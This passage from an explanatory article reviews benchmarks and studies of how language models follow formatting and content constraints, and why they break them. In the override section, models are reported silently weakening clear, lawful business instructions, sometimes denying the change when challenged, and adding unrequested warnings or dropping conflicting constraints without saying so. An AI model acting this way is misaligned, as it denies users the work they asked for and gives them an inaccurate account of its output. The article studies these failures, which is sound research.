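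These rates come from prompts with 10.5 constraints on average, and nearly all the models complied less often once a prompt had more than 15. Some constraints interfered with each other. Qwen3 tended to drop a required opening marker when it wrote JSON; with the marker, the reply would no longer be a bare JSON object. For most models, required keywords also made the readability target harder to meet, since terms like "noise cancellation" are long.

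### IFBench and the gap to IFEval

IFEval's constraints have been public since 2023, so a high score on it may partly reflect training on those constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether models could follow constraints they were unlikely to have been trained on. They collected some of its 58 new constraint types from people who use language models and wrote the rest to test basic skills such as counting and copying. They used only unreleased user messages to keep the prompts out of training data. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its task. The benchmark has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each.

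Some of the new constraints are ones a user might plausibly want, such as a reply in title case or a list with a particular separator. Others are closer to word games:

- use only words whose length is a prime number
- start each sentence with the last word of the one before
- keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions
- include at least ten palindromes of five letters or more

In mid-2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench, while OpenAI's o3 did better. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with as few as two billion parameters. Tülu scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

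Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning that they had learned its 25 constraint types rather than a general skill at following constraints. The paper cites the technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, which describes training data made by combining instructions with constraints from IFEval's list.

The gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, though, because many of the new constraints are harder. Most people would struggle to write a paragraph using only words of prime length, for example. Tülu's results before its last round of training are consistent with both overfitting and added difficulty. It passed 45.3% of IFBench's counting constraints and 35.2% of those on format, where the skills resemble IFEval's, but only 13.3% of the constraints on sentences and 7.0% of those on words, which include most of the word games.

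Pyatkin and colleagues found better evidence of overfitting by changing a constraint's range but not its type. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits below 20 than a model trained on that lower range. A model can evidently learn to follow "at most 30 sentences" without fully learning to follow "at most 10". So overfitting probably explains part of the gap between the two benchmarks, but nobody has measured how much.

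Scores on IFBench have since risen steeply. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page ranked Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each, so the best models still fail about one prompt in six. They may have acquired the general skill that IFBench was designed to measure. But IFBench's constraints and checkers are now public too, along with 29 further constraints meant for training, so developers can prepare for it much as they once did for IFEval. A score of 83% is therefore weaker evidence of a general skill now than it would have been in mid-2025.

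### Passing ten related prompts

A pass on one prompt leaves open whether the model would pass again if the user had phrased the request differently or wanted 450 words instead of 400. IFEval++, the extension by Dong and colleagues, tests this. It keeps the 541 original prompts and adds nine related ones to each, which makes 5,410 prompts in all. Dong and colleagues call the related versions "cousin prompts" and made three of each kind:

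| Kind of cousin prompt | What changes | Example, from a request for a blog post of at least 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The wording only | A blog-style article that "should be at least 400 words long" |
| Added distractor | A further, compatible constraint, which the checker ignores | The same post, with a blank line between paragraphs |
| Reconfiguration | The details of the constraint, or the task | The same post with around 450 words |

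The measure is called reliable@*k*. For one original prompt and its relatives, *k* prompts in total:

reliable@*k* = 1 if the model's replies to all *k* prompts pass the strict test, and 0 otherwise.

The benchmark score is the average over all 541 groups. With *k* = 1, only the original prompt counts, so reliable@1 is ordinary accuracy. With *k* = 10, the whole group fails if any of its ten replies contains a violation.

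Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. GPT-5 was the most reliable, but its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on reliable@10, a relative drop of 18.3%. The weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%. The rankings also changed. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval but seventh on reliable@10.

How bad is 78.4%? Suppose that GPT-5 passed every prompt with a probability of 0.959 and that a failure on one prompt had no bearing on the next. It would then pass all ten with a probability of

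0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.66.

If failures were independent, about 185 of the 541 groups would contain at least one. The actual number is 117, so failures cluster in certain groups. The clustering is much stronger in weak models. Qwen3-0.6B would have a reliable@10 score of 0.4% if its failures were independent, but it scored 22.2%.

Clustering means that a model that fails one prompt is more likely to fail its relatives. That would happen if some constraints were hard for the model however the user worded them, or if a checker were faulty, since all ten versions of a prompt share the same one. Still, GPT-5 often passed some versions of a prompt and failed others. It failed 22 of the original prompts, so in the other 95 groups with a failure it passed the original and failed at least one relative, which a user who tried only the original would have missed.

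Those 95 groups don't all show sensitivity to wording, because the ten prompts differ in difficulty. "Around 450 words" allows a narrower range of lengths than "at least 400 words", and a distractor gives the model one more thing to do. If the related prompts are harder on average, part of the drop from 95.9% to 78.4% comes from difficulty rather than inconsistency. The argument for clustering still holds, because harder prompts would lower the score expected under independence below 66%, further from the real score.

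When results are separated by kind of change, GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of groups. The figure was 88.7% for reconfigurations and 86.5% for distractors. Rephrasing alone therefore lowers GPT-5's score by five or six points over four prompts, and the other changes lower it somewhat more.

In these tests the models generally picked the most likely token at every step, so the drops come from the changes in the prompts rather than from chance. With random sampling, a model can also fail when the same prompt is repeated. To measure this effect, Dong and colleagues turned sampling on, gave four models every original prompt ten times, and counted how often all ten replies passed.

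| Model | Original prompt, once | Original prompt, all ten attempts | Ten related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

All four models lost more points on related prompts than on repeated ones. Llama lost 21 points on related prompts and 6.5 on repeated ones. Qwen3-8B lost almost 29 and almost 17 respectively, so both changes in the prompt and random token sampling make it less reliable.

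The same randomness can help a model that gets several attempts. In another experiment, Dong and colleagues sampled several replies to each prompt and counted the prompt as passed if any reply satisfied the checker. With three samples, the small Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B's single-attempt score of 71.0%. Many of Qwen3-4B's failures were therefore on constraints it could satisfy, but not reliably.

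### The least stable constraints

Dong and colleagues also report results by constraint for six models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-32B. The table gives averages over the six.

| Constraint | Pass rate | All ten related prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Title in double angle brackets | 99.1% | 96.0% |
| Postscript | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| No commas | 97.9% | 86.6% |
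| Reply in a given language | 97.8% | 82.2% |
| Forbidden words | 94.3% | 69.8% |
| All lowercase | 93.0% | 76.3% |
| JSON | 92.5% | 56.8% |
| Number of words | 89.7% | 63.3% |
| Number of sentences | 86.2% | 55.4% |
| All uppercase | 79.7% | 38.7% |
| Letter frequency | 74.2% | 49.5% |

Dong and colleagues label the first column as ordinary accuracy, but it is probably an average over all ten versions. For example, GPT-5 scores 80.4% for uppercase, which is impossible on the 25 original prompts of that type.

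Models are most consistent on constraints they can satisfy by adding one element, such as a title or a postscript. They are less consistent on exact counts and on constraints that apply to every word or letter. The six models passed the JSON constraint 92.5% of the time, but they passed all ten versions in only slightly more than half the groups. The failures must be spread thinly across many groups, so a developer who tries a JSON prompt two or three times will often miss the problem.

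Uppercase is the least stable constraint here, although Skripko found it too easy to keep. Length is one likely reason, because a single lowercase letter breaks the rule and an IFEval reply may be a whole essay, while a function parameter usually holds a phrase or a few sentences. The checker may also wrongly fail some replies. Like the lowercase checker, it passes a reply only if it detects the text as English, which may be harder when every letter is a capital.

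Models differ greatly in how reliably they follow word-count constraints. GPT-5 passed 96.0% of the word-count prompts and all ten versions in 88.0% of groups, while Qwen3-32B's figures were 83.1% and 40.0%. In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Qwen3-8B's pass rate jumped up and down as the limit changed, and changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made many prompts fail.

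### The same count in different words

IFEval++ can't fully separate the effects of wording and difficulty, because most of its related prompts change more than the wording. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They wrote 100 short factual tasks, each with a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and stated the target in several equivalent ways. Every model answered each version three times. A reply passed only if the whole visible output had exactly the right number of words.

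| Wording | Replies with the exact count |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly *N* words." | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly *N* words." | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly *N* words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than *N* words." | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than *N* words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than *N*." | 28.9% |

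These are averages over 11 models. Zhan and colleagues left two Gemini models out of the main results because the models' recorded replies were nearly always far too short, which may have been due to a fault in how the researchers collected them.

Even the plainest wording produced the right count only half the time, which seems low compared with the word-count results on IFEval. Two differences between the tests probably explain most of the gap. IFEval accepts any length above or below a limit, or near a target, while this test required an exact number. GPT-5.5 also ran with its reasoning switched off, so it couldn't draft an answer and count the words before replying. On the plain wording, GPT-5.5 scored 62.7% and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 82.3%.

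The table doesn't support negation as the cause of the lower scores, since the double negative "Do not fail to answer" did no harm. Zhan and colleagues then tried two positive versions on nine models. The plain instruction scored 54.9%, a longer positive sentence scored 48.2%, and "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly *N*" scored 36.7%, only three points above the worst wording in the table. Length and the position of the number evidently also matter.

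Five people read six of the wordings and judged whether each required exactly *N* words. All five agreed every time on both the plain version and "Your answer should have no length other than *N* words", yet the models scored 12.2 points lower on the second. Five annotators are few, but their agreement makes it hard to blame the drop on ambiguity.

The size of the effect depends on the model. Under the worst wording in the table, Opus 4.8 fell only from 82.3% to 79.0%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 54.7% to 4.7%. Haiku sometimes missed by a single word. In a five-word task, it correctly wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet." under the plain instruction but added "here" at the end under the other. Opus dropped from first place to fifth, with 24.0%, when the instruction was "Use no word count except *N*". That wording reversed the order of about a quarter of all pairs of models, so a ranking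 based on one template may partly reflect how well the template suits each model.

Other constraints were also sensitive to wording, to different degrees. When a keyword had to appear exactly once, six models averaged 77.4% under a positive instruction and 44.3% under an "avoid" version. The lower score was mostly due to models leaving the word out. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the scores were 89.4% and 80.6%, so bad wording evidently matters less when the target is looser.

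For JSON the effect went the other way. The same six models averaged 13.1% compliance under the positive wording and 20.6% under the "avoid" wording. Compliance required the whole output to be parseable JSON with exactly the right fields, and nearly all the failures were outputs that didn't parse. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero under every wording. It seems more likely that they wrapped each object in a code fence, which the strict parser would reject, than that they couldn't write JSON.

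### Constraints that go against a model's habits

A ban on bullet points tests a model only if it would otherwise have used them. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed around this problem. The researchers first had each model answer 910 questions with no instructions on format and recorded which of 66 features, such as headings, lists and closing invitations, appeared in each answer. They then gave the models 5,000 new instructions based on the same questions, each with three constraints. A constraint counts as a correction if it forbids something the model did in its free answer or requires something it left out. The model doesn't see its earlier answer, so "correction" here means a departure from the model's habit, not a revision of a text.

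Gao and colleagues report two scores. The first is the share of instructions on which the model meets all three constraints. The second, the correction rate, covers only the constraints that oppose the free answer, and the model must meet them in every instruction where they occur.

A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a model's unconstrained answer has bullet points and a closing invitation but no headings. The first instruction requires headings, no bullets and no invitation. The second requires headings and no bullets, and the third requires only no bullets. The second and third are filled out with constraints the model meets anyway. The model meets every constraint except the headings in the second instruction, so it fully complies with two of the three instructions, or 66.7%.

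For the correction rate, Gao and colleagues look at single demands, pairs and sets of three:

1. Two single demands occur more than once. The model always avoids bullets but doesn't always add headings, so it succeeds on one of two.
2. There are three possible pairs. Two include headings and fail because of the second instruction, so it succeeds on one of three.
3. The only set of three includes headings and fails.

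The correction rate is the mean of 1/2, 1/3 and 0, or 27.8%.

The results for five of the ten models tested show a similar gap:

| Model | All three constraints met | Correction rate | Single corrections | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 82.8% | 64.7% | 80.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 62.3% | 78.6% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.4% | 44.8% | 65.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.5% | 47.8% | 67.0% | 30.7% |
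| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 42.3% | 63.7% | 22.0% |

Even the best model sustained a set of three corrections only half the time. The instructions are deliberately hard, because Gao and colleagues discarded those that were easiest for the ten models. Two language models judged the replies and disagreed on about 12% of the verdicts, so small differences in the table mean little. Each model also has its own list of corrections, so the correction rate is better suited to describing a single model than to ranking models.

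Much of the gap between the two scores comes from requiring the model to follow every instruction. Whether a constraint goes against the model's habits matters less, at least in Qwen3.6-27B, the only model for which Gao and colleagues measured this directly. With one constraint per prompt, the model met 86.8% of the constraints that opposed its unconstrained answer and 91.3% of those that agreed with it. With all three constraints in one prompt, it met 84.1% and 87.3%. Habit therefore made a difference of three to five percentage points. With three constraints together, the model still broke about one in eight of those that its unconstrained answer had already satisfied.

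A longer prompt can prevent some of these failures. Gao and colleagues added a fixed procedure to every instruction for Qwen3.5-9B, which told the model to list the constraints, plan a minimal structure, add nothing unrequested, then check the reply and revise it. The share of instructions for which the model met all three constraints rose from 52.8% to 65.2%. But in IFEval++, Dong and colleagues found no improvement from a system prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions well.

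Users often ask for a revision of a text they can already see, as in the IFBench prompts that call for a rewrite. Having a draft to work from can apparently help a model a great deal, though not every model benefits. Pyatkin and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on constraints. The version built from a finished chat model passed 45.9% of the prompts when the constraint came with the request and 71.7% when the prompt asked for a rewrite to meet it. The version built from a bare pretrained model fell from 55.8% to 50.0%.

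## Why models break constraints they can read

A model that returns valid JSON for nine versions of a prompt and fails on the tenth can evidently read the instruction and write JSON, so the failure must have another cause. Researchers have proposed several: trained habits, the influence of earlier replies in the conversation, the way models process text, long reasoning, and a preference for a different answer. More than one can affect the same reply, which makes them hard to separate.

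### Trained habits

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests models' habits by reversing the conventions of their training data. The researchers had worked with people who write example replies for instruction tuning, and noticed that these writers keep to an idealised style, with readable layout, correct answers and code that follows best practice. They then created eight types of instruction that contradict such conventions. One type requires unusual formatting, such as advice from several angles with no bullets, lists or paragraph breaks. Others require code without comments, deliberately wrong answers or text with planned errors.

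Experts wrote the first prompts, language models generated many more, and experts reviewed the results. The final set has 1,012 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. LLM judges scored the replies. Zhang and colleagues tuned the judges until their verdicts were 98% accurate against human scores.

On the English half, OpenAI's o3 did best with 75.7%, and a small Qwen3 model without reasoning did worst with 30.4%. Two of the eight types concern the form of the reply. These are the English scores under the labels in the paper:

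| Model | All eight types | "Counter-conventional formatting" | "Code without comments" |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning | 75.7% | 68.4% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 73.7% | 72.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67.2% | 47.5% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54.2% | 57.9% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.0% | 29.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 40.3% | 21.7% | 85.4% |

The labels of the last two columns are probably swapped. The paper's statistics list 41 formatting prompts and 99 code prompts in the English half. But GPT-5's formatting score, 72.73% before rounding, is exactly 72 out of 99, and o3's code score of 82.93% is exactly 34 out of 41. Nearly all the other scores in the two columns fit the same pattern. If the statistics are right, the models followed bans on bullets fairly well and bans on code comments much less well. Whichever labels are correct, both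 columns test a ban on something that developers train models to produce, and the results are very different, so "trained habit" is too broad to predict which constraints a model will break.

The study also has no matched control, so a low score could mean that a habit overrode the instruction or that the instruction was difficult. Zhang and colleagues inferred the habits from their experience of training data rather than measuring them in each model. Gao and colleagues did measure habits in Qwen3.6-27B, and found that going against one lowered scores by only three to five percentage points.

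*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), a study of small models, has a design that better separates the two explanations. It gives a model a familiar task with an instruction that conflicts with the usual goal, then scores the output against the usual answer. Suppose the instruction is to label positive film reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive". If the instruction merely confused the model, the errors would be scattered, but if the model defaulted to the usual task, it would label positive reviews "positive" and negative ones "negative".

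Newer models still break instructions on tasks they can otherwise do. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes instructions that depart from the agents' default behaviour. In 30.6% of failed attempts, the agent reached the right final state and gave an acceptable final response but violated an instruction. Instructions on what to say and how to format it were among those the agents violated most often. The agents could do the task in these attempts, but the results don't show that habit caused the violations.

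### Earlier replies in the conversation

A chat model also learns from the earlier turns of a conversation. If its previous replies are all in French, it is more likely to reply in French again, even when the user asked for Russian. Camassa and Shiller (2026) measured the strength of this effect in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*.

In Camassa and Shiller's simplest experiment, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". The user then asks several factual questions, and after each one Camassa and Shiller insert the answer "EU" as if the model had given it. Finally, the user asks a new question and the model gives its own answer. "USA" counts as following the instruction and "EU" as following the pattern.

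They varied the number of inserted answers from one to 50, with 35 sets of questions at each of 12 lengths. Five versions of the experiment used fixed phrases like "USA". Eight used tasks, such as translating each question into Russian after a history of French translations, or writing JavaScript after a history of Python. The table shows six of the 13 models. The "half" columns give the smallest number of inserted answers tested at which the model followed the instruction at most half the time.

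| Model | Fixed phrase: average compliance | Fixed phrase: half | Task: average compliance | Task: half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | Never | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

A single contrary answer reduced compliance with the fixed-phrase instruction to half or less for GPT-5.2, Gemini and Qwen3. General ability doesn't explain which models resisted. Llama 3.3 did so despite being older than most of the others, and compliance with fixed phrases did not correlate significantly with scores on IFBench or on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

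Most models kept following an instruction longer when it set a task than when it required a fixed phrase. Tasks make the model engage with the question, but they also produce longer and more varied replies, so Camassa and Shiller ran two further experiments on three models to separate these effects. In one, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities" and reply with only that word. In the other, it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences on a set topic. Models broke the one-word instruction about as easily as the fixed-phrase ones, and followed the set-topic instruction at least as well as the tasks. Varied replies, rather than engagement with the question, therefore seem to help models keep following an instruction.

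Camassa and Shiller suggest that short, identical replies trigger induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier stretch of similar text and copy what came next. They did not test this mechanism, but the result matters for programs that use a chat model to return one label at a time. If the wrong label or a stray full stop appears in the conversation history a few times, the model may well keep repeating it. The same tendency may have contributed to ChatGPT's trouble with em dashes, since users usually complained about them in conversations already full of them.

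Reasoning before the answer greatly increased compliance in both models tested with it. GPT-5.2's compliance rose from 17% to 64% on fixed phrases and from 57% to 92% on tasks. The paper's main table gives 10% instead of 17%, but the gain is large either way. Hermes-4 70B rose from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% on tasks.

The remaining failures took at least two forms. In one trace of Hermes's written reasoning, the model mentions both the instruction to translate into Russian and the 43 French translations, goes back and forth over which language to use, and concludes that the user probably meant French. In another, it identifies the earlier "EU" answers as a mistake and writes that it will answer "USA" from then on, but still outputs "EU".

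The Russian case is arguably not a failure. A user who receives 43 French translations without objecting may be happy with French, and a human assistant might assume the same. This makes the experiment artificial, and its rates don't indicate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

### Tokens and counting

Some constraints are hard to follow because of how models read and write text. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. Common words are usually one token, but rare words are split into several. The number doesn't show how the token is spelled, so the model has to learn the spelling from its training text. The model also writes one token at a time and can't go back to change an earlier one.

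A lowercase rule suits token-by-token generation. "Canberra" and "canberra" are different tokens or sequences of tokens, so the model only has to choose the lowercase form at each step, regardless of how much it has written or has left to write.

To meet an exact word count, a model has to choose words that fit the number it has left. Suppose the user wants a six-word sentence and the model has written "canberra is the capital of". Those are five words, so the model can finish with "australia". For a seven-word sentence, it would have needed to add a word such as "city" before "of". The model has to work out its position from the text so far, because it has no built-in counter that goes up by one after each word, and the number of tokens is only a rough guide to the number of words. Letter counts are harder still, because the model must also use the spelling of every token to keep a total.

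Pass rates on IFEval++ follow this order, with lowercase the easiest of the three and letter frequency the hardest. Uppercase is the exception. Models also choose it token by token, but they did worse on it than on word counts. One likely reason is that tokenizers often split an uppercase word into several pieces that appear less often in training data.

Constraints that are easy at each step can still fail over a long reply. If a model had a 0.1% chance of a stray capital at each word, and these slips were independent, a 300-word reply would be free of them with a probability of

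0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

The same model would almost never fail on a one-line reply. This would explain how a model can avoid em dashes in most sentences and still use one somewhere on a full page.

The evidence for these limits is indirect, because benchmarks compare whole models, which differ in much more than their tokenizers. A direct test would change only how one model's text is split. In Skripko's test, o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, passed 86% of the letter-frequency cases, so a model with room to spell out and check its words can often count letters despite these limits. A counting limit also can't explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly stopped hitting exact word counts when only the wording of the instruction changed.

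### Long reasoning

If reasoning gives a model room to count and check, it should improve compliance. Two studies from May 2025 found the opposite.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark of 420 prompts, each a mathematics problem with one to three constraints. Of the 23 open reasoning models tested, the best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on only 50.7% of the prompts. Models complied more often on primary-school problems than on competition problems, and less often when their reasoning was longer. Limiting the length of the reasoning raised compliance but lowered mathematical accuracy. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer.

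Parts of this pattern could have other causes. Harder problems lead to longer reasoning, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate. Fu and colleagues also stopped each output at 16,384 tokens, and a reply cut off at that limit can't end with a required phrase.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, made a more direct comparison by giving the same models IFEval prompts with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Scores fell for 13 of 14 models, but by very different amounts:

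| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, then self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 74.3% |

Li and colleagues went through all 541 prompts by hand to see where reasoning made a difference. Reasoning helped with valid JSON, with quotation marks around the whole reply, and with unusual requirements such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when the model planned the content at length and then overlooked a simple rule, such as a word limit or a ban on capitals. It also led models to add helpful extras, such as an English explanation after a reply that had to be in another language.

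One possible mechanism is a drop in attention to the constraint. Attention is the weighting a model uses to draw on earlier tokens, and the measured share that went to the constraint's words while the models wrote their answers fell after step-by-step reasoning. Some of this drop is probably arithmetic, because attention weights add up to one and a few hundred tokens of reasoning will take up some of the total even if the model uses the constraint just as well as before.

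The last column of the table is evidence against a general rule that more reasoning means less compliance. Self-review makes the model reason more, but about whether its draft meets the instructions, and three of the five models scored higher with it than when they answered directly.

Unlike the 2025 studies, most results from 2026 show reasoning improving compliance. In Camassa and Shiller's experiments, it did so greatly. In *Inverse IFEval*, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% on the English prompts, compared with 40.3% for the version without thinking, and 70.6% compared with 43.3% on the Chinese prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that answers at once can do only a fixed amount of computation before its first token, which may be too little to work out an unusual instruction. Reasoning adds computation and lets the model draft a reply and correct it. They didn't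 test these steps separately. Thinking also lowered Qwen3-235B's score in the column labelled "code without comments", from 85.4% to 79.7%.

The newer tests use different constraints and models from the older ones, so they don't refute the finding that reasoning can make a model ignore a word limit. They do rule out long reasoning as a general cause of violations. The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length, which would also explain why a procedure for listing and checking constraints helped Qwen3.5-9B in ReFormBench.

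*ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as which language to reason in. Even the best open model complied in fewer than 25% of its reasoning traces, but a model could fail this test and still format its final reply perfectly.

### Overriding an instruction

Sometimes a model doesn't follow an instruction that it seems to understand and be able to follow, apparently because it favours a different result. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) looked for this in business writing, using 145 prompts with clear, lawful instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated or writing a personnel policy. The paper defines a silent override as a reply that weakens or changes the instruction without telling the user.

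Claude Opus 5.5 overrode the instruction on 42.8% of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with Gemini 4 Neon the highest at 13.8%. The two Claude rates count every scheduled prompt, including some without a complete result. Excluding the incomplete results raises the rates to 46.3% and 35.8%. Overrides were most common in legal work, where the Claude models overrode 70.8% of the instructions and the others 19.9%.

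AlShikh then challenged 65 of the Claude overrides over four turns. In 75.4% of cases, the model's replies stated outright that it had substituted its own judgement. In 20%, they deflected, denied the change or kept the caveats. These admissions are weak evidence of what caused the edits, since a model under pressure may repeat whatever explanation the user suggests. The large difference between models on the same prompts is better evidence that the overrides come from training rather than unclear instructions.

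The study concerns content more than format. A contract can have exactly the requested length and layout and still contain weaker terms. But content and format problems can overlap. If a user asks whether two medicines are safe together and wants only "yes" or "no", a model may add a warning because it treats a bare answer as dangerous. A checker would record the warning and a chatty closing remark as the same violation.

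Camassa and Shiller found clearer evidence that content affects whether models follow simple instructions on wording. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87% compliance when the required phrase was true or friendly, such as "I love being helpful", and 6% when it was false or hostile, such as "I hate being helpful". The two phrases are equally easy to write, so inability can't explain the difference. In both cases, the replies inserted into the conversation history contained the opposite phrase, so the 6% reflects both the model's resistance to the instruction and the influence of earlier replies containing a phrase it was more inclined to write. Llama 3.3 showed a gap of only one percentage point.

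A model also has to choose when two constraints conflict, and it may not tell the user that it has chosen. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find conflicting constraints in a prompt. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. Yet the models rarely told the user about a conflict or asked which constraint mattered more. To the user, the result looks like an ordinary violation of whichever constraint the model dropped.

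### Signals inside the model

Researchers can look for the cause of a violation in a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and writing the reply. They often use a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict something about the model's behaviour from those numbers.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) applied probes to prompts in which the developer's system prompt forbids something the user requests. In three models, the probes predicted which instruction would win with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. In similar work, *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) found that signals related to the decision appear early in the model's processing.

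A model doesn't necessarily use a signal that a probe can read from its activations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* found that equally accurate probes can point in different directions in activation space, so accuracy alone can't identify the direction that drives the outcome. The usual test is steering, which means changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. The same paper reports that Zeng's steering, which used directions taken from social cues such as authority, did not reliably change which instruction the model followed.

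*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict success on a task before the model had written anything, and compared them with a baseline that used only prompt length. Such baselines matter because a probe may be detecting that a prompt is hard rather than that the model is about to fail.

Other evidence suggests that instructions take effect as the model writes its reply. *Instructions Shape Production of Language, not Processing* (2026) used probes on five yes-or-no judgement tasks. When the researchers varied the prompts, the task information in the input tokens stayed largely the same and had little connection with behaviour, while the information in the output tokens varied. This fits the Hermes trace in which the model understood the instruction and still wrote "EU".

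None of these studies tested a rule such as writing in lowercase or staying under a word limit. They make it plausible that a model's activations contain information about an upcoming violation, but they don't show that the model represents it *as* a violation. A probe that predicts the model will follow the user's instruction over a conflicting one would work equally well if the model had no representation of breaking a rule.

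Models' reports of their own behaviour are less reliable than the probes. Camassa and Shiller asked each model, just before the final question, whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but mainly because most models predicted they would follow the pattern and then did. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of cases but followed it in 93%. Asking for a prediction also changed compliance, which fell from 41% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose from 10% to 33% for GPT-5.2.

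### Inability, lapse and choice

The causes fall into three groups: inability, lapse and choice. In a lapse, the model could have complied and had no apparent reason not to. In a choice, it identified the instruction but wrote something else to serve another aim.

| Cause | Usual group | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained habit | Lapse | The model reverts to its default style but complies on other attempts |
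| Earlier replies | Lapse, sometimes choice | The model complies once the earlier replies are gone |
| Tokens and counting | Inability when the model can't reason first | It fails under every wording but succeeds with room to count |
| Long reasoning | Lapse | It complies when it answers directly or reviews its draft |
| Competing aim | Choice | It keeps making the same change, and stops when the content of the instruction is harmless |

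Both Hermes replies continued the pattern, but their traces belong to different groups. In one, the model chose French, resolving the conflict in favour of what it inferred the user wanted. In the other, the model decided to write "USA" but wrote "EU", a lapse at the last step. A checker that scored only the replies would give both zero.

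## When a format error hides a right answer

Many benchmarks require a fixed format only so that a program can find the answer, often one word or number in a reply of several hundred words. When the program misses or misreads a right answer, the published score understates how often the model is right.

### From a reply to a mark

A typical scorer works in four steps:

1. The prompt tells the model to end its reply in a fixed way, for example with "Final answer:" and then the answer.
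2. An extractor searches the reply for that ending and takes the text after it. The search uses a regular expression, or regex, which is a pattern describing the text to look for.
3. A normaliser removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as capitals, extra spaces or a final full stop.
4. A matcher compares the result with the reference answer, the one that the test's writers recorded as right.

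Scoring can miss a right answer at two points. In a parse failure, the extractor finds no answer in the expected place, as when a model solves the problem but ends with "So x is 45." In a matching error, the extractor finds the answer but the matcher wrongly rejects it, for example by treating "45 cm" as different from "45".

An exact-match scorer compares the whole text with "canberra", so it accepts only A of the five replies about the capital of Australia. A more tolerant scorer might take the last line, remove asterisks and convert the text to lowercase before comparing.

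| Reply | Right city | Exact match | Text the tolerant scorer compares | Tolerant scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `canberra` | Yes | Right | `canberra` | Right |
| B: `Canberra` | Yes | Wrong | `canberra` | Right |
| C: preamble, then `canberra` | Yes | Wrong | `canberra` | Right |
| D: `**canberra**` | Yes | Wrong | `canberra` | Right |
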